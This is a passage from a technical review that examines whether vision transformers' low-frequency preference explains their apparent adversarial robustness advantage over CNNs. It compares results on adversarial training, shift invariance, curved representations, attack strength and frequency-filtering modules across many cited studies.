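The results for distilled networks are harder to reconcile with that explanation. Bai, Yuan and colleagues found that distillation from a CNN made ViT-B use high frequencies better, which should make it easier to attack. Yet under AutoAttack at 0.001, the distilled DeiT-B is twice as robust as the ordinary one, and the two smaller DeiT models gained 13 and 8 points. The frequency measurements and the attack results come from different trained networks, so the two trends conflict but don't directly refute the explanation.

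Pre-training also gives mixed evidence. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) found that masked autoencoding made normally trained ViTs less robust under AutoAttack. This fits the frequency explanation, because SimMIM, a similar method, had increased ViT-B's use of high frequencies. But in the same study, pre-training on ImageNet-21K made a ViT more robust, although it too had increased the use of high frequencies. That pre-training made Swin less robust, so the direction of the effect depends on the network.

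### Robustness after adversarial training

Networks without adversarial training fail completely at the larger budget of 4/255, but adversarially trained networks can be compared there. Bai, Mei and colleagues trained both their networks on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step, then tested them at 4/255.

Their first attempt to adversarially train DeiT-S collapsed, leaving about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. They concluded that strong augmentation and adversarial perturbations together made the training images too hard. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised accuracy to about 44%.

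ResNet-50, by contrast, collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with the strong augmentations, so it kept its usual training recipe. Replacing its activation function, ReLU, with the smoother GELU that transformers use did help. ReLU sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero, whereas GELU bends gradually.

| Network and recipe | Activation | Ordinary accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
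|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CNN recipe | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50, CNN recipe | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S, transformer recipe | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S, CNN recipe | GELU | 59.9% | 31.9% | Not reported |

Under AutoAttack, the CNN scores 9 points below the transformer when it uses ReLU, but switching to GELU reduces the difference to 0.01 points. A CNN can therefore match a ViT of about the same size without attention or patches. A researcher who had tested only the ReLU version would probably have attributed the 9-point gap to those features.

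The networks in the equal pair were not trained the same way, however; each used the recipe that suits it. Both can be trained with the CNN recipe, and under it the ResNet-50 with GELU leads DeiT-S by about 8 points. Under the transformer recipe, the ResNet-50 might not train at all. There is no neutral recipe for comparing them, but none of these results shows an inherent advantage for the ViT.

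This result alone doesn't rule out a role for frequency. Chang and colleagues found that giving ResNet-50 a smoother activation function could make it more sensitive to low frequencies relative to high ones. GELU may therefore have brought the CNN closer to the ViT in both robustness and frequency sensitivity, but Bai, Mei and colleagues did not measure the frequency sensitivity of either network.

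The two architectures are also similarly robust on CIFAR-10. Shao, Shi and colleagues adversarially trained a ViT-B with 4-pixel patches and a Wide ResNet for 20 epochs, with perturbations of up to 8/255. After ordinary PGD training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.6% for the ViT and 48.4% for the Wide ResNet. With TRADES, a method that balances accuracy against stability under attack, the figures were 49.2% and 49.3%. The ViT was several points more accurate on unperturbed images, possibly because it had been pre-trained on larger photographs.

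*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) makes a more modern comparison, between ViTs and ConvNeXts. ConvNeXts were the most robust to L-infinity attacks at several model sizes, but ViTs did best against L1 and L2 attacks, which were not used in training. Which architecture is more robust therefore depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation.

Both winning designs had a convolutional stem, a few small convolution layers that replace the single patch embedding. The stem improved robustness in Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained models, whereas a ResNet front end was associated with lower robustness in Shao, Shi and colleagues' normally trained models. If picking up fine local detail were harmful in itself, adding convolution should not help an adversarially trained ViT. However, the two stems differ in size and design, so adversarial training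 alone might not explain the reversal.

Swin's ranking against ViT also reverses after adversarial training. In the public models, Swin-B kept only 2.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.001, far below any of the ViT-B networks. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), ten epochs of basic adversarial training left Swin-B at 37.9% and ViT-B at 28.8% at 4/255. A modified training method raised ViT-B to 34.6% and Swin-B only to 38.6%. The ranking at tiny budgets after ordinary training evidently doesn't reliably predict how well an architecture will learn to resist larger attacks.

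Training recipes still matter as much as architectures. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 44.4% under AutoAttack for ConvNeXt-T, a CNN. The two networks from Bai, Mei and colleagues reached 35.5% and are only slightly smaller. The paper also cites a Swin-B at 47.4%, almost ten points above the basic version in the previous comparison. A difference of a few points between one trained ViT and one trained CNN is therefore weak evidence about either family.

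### What adversarial training does to a CNN's frequencies

Adversarial training changes a CNN in the direction that the frequency explanation associates with ViTs. Yin and colleagues made heat maps of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 before and after adversarial training. Adversarial training made the network far more robust to high-frequency waves but less robust at the very lowest frequencies. It also changed the spectrum of PGD perturbations from nearly flat to concentrated at low frequencies, much like the spectrum of natural images.

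The loss at low frequencies is real but narrow. It appeared most clearly in a test with random noise confined to the central 3-by-3 block of coefficients, where the normally trained network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. That block contains only the average brightness and waves of at most one cycle in each direction. The noise had a norm of 8, which in a single 32-by-32-pixel colour channel typically changes each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. Such noise resembles a large shift in lighting more than an adversarial perturbation.

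Results on ordinary corruptions follow the same pattern. Adversarial training lowered accuracy under simulated fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, from 90.0% to 72.6%. It raised accuracy under shot noise, which contains much more high-frequency energy, from 67.7% to 82.8%. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell by 9 points, which explains some of the loss in fog.

Yin and colleagues suggest that high frequencies are easier for a network to ignore because natural images have so little energy there. Consistent with this, *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) examined inputs, filters and activations and found that adversarially trained networks concentrate on low-frequency information and learn high-frequency information poorly.

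In Chen and colleagues' experiments, attacks already reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet at low and middle frequencies, as they did for ViTs. But as more of the high frequencies returned, accuracy under attack settled at the network's robust accuracy instead of falling rapidly to zero, as it did for ordinary CNNs and ViTs.

Together, those two results fit poorly with the frequency explanation. The low and middle frequencies of an attack reduce the accuracy of both an ordinary ViT and an adversarially trained CNN, but at a budget of 8/255 the ViT misclassifies every image and the CNN does not. A model can therefore have a ViT-like frequency curve and no robustness at that budget.

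Chen and colleagues also compared the spectra of clean and attacked images, and found the differences mainly at middle and high frequencies for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. This seems to contradict Yin and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Yin and colleagues measured the perturbation itself, while Chen and colleagues divided the attacked image's spectrum by the clean one's. For example, an attack might add 5 to a low-frequency wave of strength 100 and 1 to a high-frequency wave of strength 1. Most of the perturbation is then at low frequency, but the low-frequency wave grows by only 5% while the high-frequency wave doubles.

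### Wider channels and weaker correlations

Using noise in octave-wide bands, Subramanian and colleagues found instead that adversarial training widened the range of frequencies to which a ResNet-50 was sensitive. Among their 76 networks, a ViT-B had the narrowest range, at 2.30 octaves (the highest frequency is about 5 times the lowest), and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the widest, at 5.98 octaves (about 63 times), which is nearly the whole span of the test.

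Among the adversarially trained ResNet-50s, the more robust ones tended to have wider frequency ranges. If a narrow range made networks robust, adversarial training should have narrowed it. The comparison doesn't show how robust the ViT is, because Subramanian and colleagues attacked at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, which is large enough to defeat almost any normally trained network.

Part of the widening may come from the test, which used low-contrast pictures and a fixed threshold of 50% accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast pictures even without noise. A network that starts at 60% accuracy reaches the threshold after losing 10 points, while one that starts at 90% has to lose 40. The weaker network would then look sensitive at every frequency, making the range estimated from the fitted curve wide. Each noise condition also used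 only about 34 pictures, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost 9 points.

To avoid the first problem, Gavrikov and Keuper divided each accuracy by the network's accuracy on noise-free, low-contrast images. They also used the whole ImageNet validation set. They then compared this measure, the two frequency scores and shape bias with how well their 48 ResNet-50s generalised, including under PGD. They concluded that none of the biases was enough to predict overall generalisation.

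Their analysis also explains why earlier studies could find stronger links between frequency and robustness. Many correlations disappeared when they fixed the architecture, and some held only among adversarially trained networks or had the opposite sign there. A plot that mixes ViTs, CNNs and adversarially trained models may show a correlation between frequency and robustness because the groups differ in both. That would not mean that moving a single network towards low frequencies makes it more robust.

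### Steering a CNN towards low frequencies

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested that step directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They used CNNs that an earlier project had trained to classify images while also matching brain activity recorded from people looking at pictures. Networks matched to later stages of the visual system were more robust, and the researchers asked whether a shift in the spatial frequencies the networks relied on explained the improvement.

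They attacked each network with PGD at 4/255 and measured how the perturbation's energy divided among octaves. They call the result frequency reliance, although it describes the spectrum of an attack and not accuracy on filtered images. The rank correlations with robustness were strikingly high:

| Cycles per image side | Correlation between share of attack energy and robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
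| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

On this evidence, a network should become more robust if it relies more on the lowest frequencies or on the 28–56 band, which is also the band people use most to recognise objects. The researchers then trained new CNNs to rely more on these frequencies. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases of all frequencies outside a chosen band, so only that band carried useful information about shapes. They trained five copies under each condition.

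The training moved the attack spectra towards the chosen bands, but improved robustness at best slightly. Networks steered towards 28–56 cycles became less robust than ordinary ones, and stronger training made them worse still, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the correlation of 0.98. Steering towards low frequencies gave little or no improvement, even though it shifted the spectrum much more than brain matching had. Steering towards both bands at once, which came closest to the spectrum of the brain-matched networks, also reduced robustness.

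These results are strong evidence against the claim that low-frequency preference is enough to make a model much more robust, though they don't rule out a small contribution. In the reverse experiment, scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles lowered robustness more than scrambling only the 28–56 band did. It seems that CNNs need some reliable low-frequency information to be robust, but that depending on it doesn't make them very robust.

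Training on scrambled images might also harm robustness, because they contain patterns that no photograph has, and this harm could hide a benefit from the frequency shift. Filtering the images instead gave no robustness advantage either, though the filters shifted the spectra less precisely. All the networks were CNNs, so a ViT might respond differently to the same training.

### The missing measurement

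Adversarial training makes ViTs and CNNs similarly robust, at least in the pairs tested so far, but it is unknown whether it also makes their frequency sensitivity similar. No published study appears to have compared an adversarially trained ViT with a comparable CNN using heat maps or band-limited attacks. The closest evidence is a comparison in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* of attacks on an adversarially trained ViT and an ordinary ViT, but that comparison includes no CNN.

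The evidence from ordinary training is similarly incomplete, because no study seems to have measured both frequency reliance and adversarial robustness on one ViT and one CNN with fully matched training. Bai, Yuan and colleagues measured frequency reliance in a ViT and ResNets with the same augmentations but did not attack them, while Bai, Mei and colleagues attacked a ViT and a ResNet of equal accuracy but did not measure their frequency reliance. The argument that the frequency difference persists while the robustness gap disappears therefore combines results from different networks.

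Much of the material for a direct test already exists. Bai, Mei and colleagues released their models, and *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) changed a ResNet into a ConvNeXt step by step under adversarial training, starting from networks with similar ordinary accuracy. Band-limited attacks on DeiT-S and the equally robust ResNet-50 with GELU would be especially informative. If the ViT were still more sensitive to low frequencies and less sensitive to high ones than the ResNet, networks with either frequency pattern could be equally robust. If the two patterns had become alike, adversarial training would have removed both the frequency difference and the robustness gap, and we could not tell from this pair whether one had caused the other.

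## Is frequency the cause, or do other properties explain the gap?

Steering CNNs towards low frequencies did little to make them more robust, so ViTs' preference for low frequencies may accompany their advantage under very small attacks without causing it. CNNs may instead be easier to fool because they respond in much the same way wherever an object appears in the picture, and transformers' internal features follow a curved path as the image changes, which may misdirect attacks. There is also evidence that the frequencies an attack uses depend on the dataset as well as the network.

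### Shift invariance

A classifier is shift-invariant if moving the picture never changes the label. CNNs have much of this property built in because they use the same filters everywhere and average over all positions at the end, while ViTs have to learn it. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that shift invariance makes networks easier to attack.

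The simplest example has two classes of one image each, a white dot and a black dot on grey. Let grey be 0, white +1 and black −1, and let the image have d pixels. A linear classifier without shift invariance can use the dot's pixel alone, so an attacker has to change that pixel by 1 to reach the decision boundary. A shift-invariant linear classifier must weight all pixels equally, so it can use only the average brightness. The attacker can then cancel the white dot by darkening every pixel by 1/d, a perturbation with an L2 norm of only 1/√d. For a 28×28 image, that norm is about 0.036, compared with 1 for the classifier without shift invariance.

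Singla and colleagues proved that any linear classifier that ignores circular shifts (where pixels leaving one side re-enter on the other) can separate classes only by their average brightness. Networks trained on the two dots behaved much as predicted. Fooling the CNN took a perturbation of about 1/√d, while fooling the fully connected network took one of about 1.

In this example, the fragile classifier depends entirely on average brightness, which is the lowest frequency. The robust classifier's weights form a single dot, which has equal energy at every frequency. Relying on low frequencies therefore doesn't protect a network by itself, which is a problem for the frequency explanation.

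Singla and colleagues also varied shift invariance on MNIST. They trained networks with one convolutional layer whose filters were as wide as the image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, which makes the network fully connected. Circular padding lets the filters slide. With 28 pixels of padding, the network's prediction stayed the same after a random shift 98% of the time, compared with 18% without padding. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to PGD. Since the filters were always full-width, small filters can't explain this loss of robustness.

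On ImageNet the evidence is weaker. Two ViTs predicted the same label after an image was shifted 83.5% and 78.1% of the time, compared with 87.2% and 88.3% for two BiT ResNets. All four models had the same pre-training data, and the ViTs were much more robust. But ViT-B/16 was less than four points below the nearer ResNet, a small difference to explain a large gap in robustness, and four models are too few to rule out other causes.

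Shift invariance doesn't always do harm, either. Singla and colleagues built two artificial datasets, one from random patterns and one from pure waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. With 50 patterns per class, the average L2 perturbation needed was:

| Data | Fully connected network | Shift-invariant CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random patterns | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Pure waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

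Shifting a wave only changes its phase, so the shifted copies add no new frequencies to a class. Shifted copies of a random pattern can point in every direction and bring the classes closer together. Singla and colleagues tentatively attribute the loss of robustness to this smaller margin between classes, but they don't establish how far the explanation applies to photographs.

### The two-stripe task

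*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* tests the idea on a ViT as well. Benz and colleagues trained three small networks to tell a vertical black stripe from a horizontal one, using one 224-pixel image per class. They then searched for the smallest successful perturbation with Carlini–Wagner and DDN, two attacks that minimise the L2 norm.

| Network | Parameters | Carlini–Wagner, L2 | DDN, L2 |
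|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 4.59 million | 12.6 | 17.4 |
| Fully connected | 4.82 million | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| ViT | 4.88 million | 27.8 | 60.0 |

The CNN was the easiest to fool under both attacks. The perturbation against it repeated the other class's stripe all over the image, while the one against the fully connected network had mainly a single stripe in the centre. One would expect this if the CNN recognises a stripe anywhere and the fully connected network recognises one only where it saw one in training.

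Two images are enough to show that such a difference can occur, and that a network without attention or patches can be about as hard to fool as a ViT under Carlini–Wagner. They are too few to show how often the difference occurs or how much of the gap on photographs it explains. There are also no new images on which to test whether the networks learned anything general. For the ViT, the perturbation DDN found is more than twice as large as the one Carlini–Wagner found, so DDN evidently missed a much smaller one. Benz and colleagues themselves call the link to shift invariance vague.

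Singla and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain the result either. If the two stripes are the same size, the images have the same average brightness and a shift-invariant linear classifier couldn't separate them, so the CNN must have used something nonlinear.

The task doesn't separate shift invariance from frequency either. Stripes that repeat every 16 pixels, for example, have no energy between zero and 14 cycles per side, so repeating a stripe also moves the perturbation towards higher frequencies. The MNIST padding experiment would separate them better. If robustness fell with more padding while the perturbations kept the same spectrum, shift invariance would be reducing robustness directly. If the perturbations also moved to higher frequencies, shift invariance might be acting through frequency. The second outcome is plausible, given the earlier finding that perturbations have less high-frequency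 energy when small filters don't share weights.

### Curved features

Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) set out in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* to explain why attacks had to move images further to reach a transformer's decision boundary, even though transformers tend to be less confident than their accuracy warrants. Such low confidence normally means that images lie close to a boundary.

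To find out why, they moved each image in a straight line along the FGSM direction, in 50 steps of 0.001, and measured how sharply the path of the features in the network's second-to-last layer turned. In ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, the features kept moving in nearly the same direction. In ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, the features' path turned sharply during the first few steps for many images, so an attacker who follows the gradient at the starting point would soon be going the wrong way.

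Attention could cause such turns. A convolution's response to x + δ is the sum of its responses to x and to δ. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, which both depend on the image, so doubling the token values quadruples the score. Softmax adds further nonlinearity.

Kim and colleagues attacked the models with ten steps of iterative FGSM, which is much like PGD, using budgets of 0.001 and 0.002. Accuracy stayed high on the curved images, which had a sharp first turn, and these images raised the transformers' overall robustness above that of the CNNs.

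Kim and colleagues then added random noise to each image before computing the attack direction. The features moved in a straighter line from the new starting point, and the distance to a boundary was much shorter for Swin-T. They concluded that the original image had been close to a boundary. But the noise had a typical size of 0.05 per pixel value, at least 25 times the attack budgets, and ViT-B/16 needed noise of 0.20 to escape the curved region. The experiment shows that the original FGSM line is a poor route to the boundary, but not that a boundary lies within 0.001 of the original image. The noise itself may have moved the image closer to an error.

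Curvature only partly separates transformers from CNNs. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a CNN without attention, behaved like a transformer. In Swin-T, the GELU activation function increased the first turn by about 43 degrees per layer on average, slightly more than self-attention did (40 degrees), while ReLU in ResNet-50 increased it by only 19. Smoother activations have also raised the robustness of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and the relative sensitivity of another ResNet-50 to low frequencies, so the choice of activation function can affect curvature, robustness and frequency sensitivity.

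### Do attacks on transformers get stuck?

If curvature only misleads the attacker, a better attack would remove some of the transformers' apparent robustness. Shao and colleagues checked for this by plotting the loss on ViT-S/16 and ResNet-18 against the number of PGD steps. The ViT's loss levelled off at a much lower value than the ResNet's, and they concluded that insufficient optimisation did not explain the ViT's robustness.

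A loss that has levelled off shows that more steps of the same kind won't help, but the attack may still have stopped at a poor local optimum. Suppose an attacker can change one number δ between −1 and 1, and the network makes a mistake once the loss exceeds 2. The loss has a small peak of 1.2 at δ = 0.3 and rises to 3 at δ = −1. If the loss increases to the right at δ = 0, PGD climbs to 0.3 and stays there. Its loss curve flattens at a low value after a few steps, even though δ = −1 would have fooled the network. Shao and colleagues also ran the check at budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, whereas the ViTs' advantage is clearest at 0.001.

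Results under AutoAttack, which combines several kinds of search, are a better check. The table compares Shao and colleagues' figures for robust accuracy at 0.001:

| Network | PGD | AutoAttack | Lead over ResNeXt-50, PGD | Lead over ResNeXt-50, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 48.9% | 39.8% | 20.7 | 26.6 |
| DeiT-B | 46.6% | 20.4% | 18.4 | 7.2 |
| DeiT-B, distilled | 55.6% | 42.7% | 27.4 | 29.5 |
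| Swin-S | 40.0% | 7.9% | 11.8 | −5.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 42.4% | 15.9% | 14.2 | 2.7 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.2% | 13.2% | – | – |

For Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S, most or all of the lead under PGD came from the attack's failure to find perturbations that existed. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that smaller versions of both networks have curved features. The original ViT-B/16 also has curved features, but its lead over the CNN grew under the stronger attack, so PGD's failures don't explain that lead.

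Results on distillation are also consistent with the idea that curvature protects against simple attacks more than strong ones. Kim and colleagues found that a tiny DeiT distilled from a CNN was less curved than the ordinary version, and that smaller perturbations along the FGSM line were enough to fool it. Under AutoAttack, Shao and colleagues found the distilled version more robust, with 31.1% accuracy against 23.4% for the ordinary version. The two groups may have tested different copies of the networks.

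Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, also give a reason to doubt that curvature provides real robustness. They measured how much the path of a network's features turned from frame to frame in natural videos. Adversarial training made the paths straighter in both CNNs and transformers, and among ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, the straighter networks were more accurate under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. An ordinary ViT-B/16 had more curved paths than the raw pixels. However, a network's features could follow a straight path under natural motion and a curved one under an attack, or the reverse.

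Shao and colleagues also found a gap in certified robustness, which failed attacks cannot explain. They used randomised smoothing, in which a network classifies many noisy copies of an image and the most common label becomes the prediction. The size of the majority gives a radius within which, with high probability, no perturbation can change the prediction. At an L2 radius of 0.4, certified accuracy was 44.2% for ViT-S/16 and 31.4% for ResNet-50. On a 224×224-pixel image, that radius covers every L-infinity perturbation of up to 0.001.

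However, the guarantee applies to the network combined with the added noise and a trained denoiser. On noisy images cleaned by the denoiser, ViT-S/16 reached 64.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 47.8%, a bigger gap than the certified one. The ViT's advantage may therefore come mainly from better tolerance of imperfect denoising.

Band-limited attacks with many random starting points could test whether curvature or frequency better explains the gap. If the ViT's advantage shrank in every band as the search became more thorough, curvature would be the better explanation. If the advantage remained at high frequencies however thorough the search, that would favour the frequency explanation.

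### Does the dataset decide the frequencies?

Maiya and colleagues argue that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset rather than falling in a fixed part of the spectrum. In one experiment, they trained networks on images with 90% of the coefficients deleted from the lowest quarter of the 64 cosine frequencies, then tested the networks on ordinary images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 network can evidently learn most of the information required for classification from the rest of the spectrum, so an attacker can exploit those frequencies.

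*Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the work, reaches the same conclusion. *Rethinking Adversarial Examples Exploiting Frequency-Based Analysis* also found that the frequencies of successful perturbations can vary between datasets. Chen and colleagues found differences mainly at middle and high frequencies on all three of their datasets, but their relative measure favours high frequencies.

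The frequencies that attacks exploit depend on the dataset, which casts doubt on the premise that standard attacks are mostly high-frequency. If CNNs on ImageNet are most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, as Maiya and colleagues found, a preference for low frequencies wouldn't protect a ViT from attacks.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the two papers may define "low" differently. Maiya and colleagues illustrate their 64 frequencies with the standard cosine transform of an 8-by-8-pixel block. If they measured frequency within such blocks, their lowest quarter reaches about 56 cycles per side in a 224-pixel image. Shao and colleagues' low range ends at 16 cycles, so some of what Maiya and colleagues call low would count as high in the comparison of ViTs and CNNs.

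The dataset also can't be the whole explanation, because networks attacked on the same images can still differ. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, phase attacks on one set of images mostly changed high frequencies for ResNet-50 and low frequencies for the transformers. But those networks were trained differently, so training as well as architecture could explain the difference.

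A better test would be to train the same ViT and CNN on several datasets whose labels depend on different frequencies. Researchers could control which frequencies predict the label by planting signals in the images, as in studies of small filters. If frequency causes the gap, the ViT's robustness advantage should be largest when fine detail predicts the label, and should shrink or reverse when only coarse detail does.

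### Changing the frequencies inside a network

Changing a network's use of frequency and measuring what happens to its robustness is a more direct test of cause than comparing different networks. Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, did this with a module that they inserted into CNNs before adversarial training. The module blurs a feature map x to get its low-frequency part x̂, then recombines the two parts:

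$$\mathrm{FPCM}(x) = \alpha\hat{x} + (1-\alpha)(x-\hat{x})$$

The network learns a weight α for each channel. Bu and colleagues kept α between 0.5 and 1, so that low frequencies count at least as much as high ones.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the module raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.4% to 49.3% after standard adversarial training, and from 49.6% to 49.9% after TRADES. A Wide ResNet trained with TRADES improved from 52.3% to 52.9%. These gains are small, but gradient masking probably does not explain them, because the blur is a linear operation that lets gradients through and one part of AutoAttack needs no gradients.

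It is less certain that the gains come from frequency. Bu and colleagues also trained versions of ResNet-18 with a fixed α, and their figures suggest that these used TRADES:

| Version of ResNet-18 | Effect on the features | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Without the module | None | 52.5% |
| α = 0.1 | Favours high frequencies | 53.2% |
| α = 0.5 | Halves everything | 53.9% |
| α = 0.9 | Favours low frequencies | 54.2% |
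| α learned | Favours low frequencies | 54.8% |

When α is 0.5, the formula reduces to 0.5x, so the module halves the features without changing the balance of frequencies. Robust accuracy still rose by 1.4 points, out of a total gain of 2.2. Even the version that favoured high frequencies did better than the network without the module. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from something other than the balance of frequencies, perhaps the effect of weaker features on training.

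The remaining gain does vary with frequency. When Bu and colleagues halved the blur's cut-off twice, with α learned, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.1% to 50.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82.6% to 80.3%. Suppressing high frequencies inside a CNN appears to help, but by about one percentage point, far less than the gap between ViT-B/16 and ResNeXt-50 at a perturbation budget of 0.001. The budgets and training differ too much to compare the two effects directly.

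### Filtering the input

Bu and colleagues object to the simpler approach of blurring the image before the network receives it, because blurring permanently removes detail the network needs and each dataset requires its own cut-off. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes evidence for the first objection. Some classes can't be recognised accurately without high frequencies, so a network that learns to favour low frequencies loses accuracy on those classes.

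Bu and colleagues compared their module with frequency regularisation, an earlier method that filters the input and also penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. Under AutoAttack, a Wide ResNet scored 55.2% with their module and 52.1% with frequency regularisation. But they also perturbed the weights when training with their module, and that technique scores 53.9% without the module. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from where the filter is placed. Frequency regularisation also did no better than plain TRADES, which scored 52.3% without a filter.

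Yin and colleagues put a low-pass filter in front of a CNN that had not been adversarially trained. The filter improved accuracy on noisy or blurred images and reduced it on images with fog or altered contrast. They tested the filtered network only on ordinary corruptions like these.

A low-pass filter can test whether frequency is the cause only if the attack takes the filter into account. Perturbations above the cut-off no longer reach the network, so an informed attacker puts the whole perturbation below it. Suppose the loss gradient has an L2 norm of 4 at low frequencies and 3 at high ones, which gives 5 in total. Adding the filter to the finished network reduces the best L2 attack's effect from 5 to 4. If the network is then trained on filtered images, it has to distinguish the classes by low frequencies alone, and its low-frequency gradient may grow. If that gradient reaches 5, the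 best attack is as effective as it was without the filter.

If the frequency account is right, some of the protection should survive this training. Researchers could check by training ordinary CNNs behind filters with several cut-offs, attacking each one through its filter at budgets around 0.001, and comparing them with a ViT trained on unfiltered images. A second test could use wider convolution kernels, which are also supposed to shift the CNN towards low frequencies but don't remove anything from the image. If both changes gave the CNN a frequency profile similar to the ViT's, but neither brought its adversarial sensitivity closer to the ViT's, something other than frequency would have to explain most of the gap.
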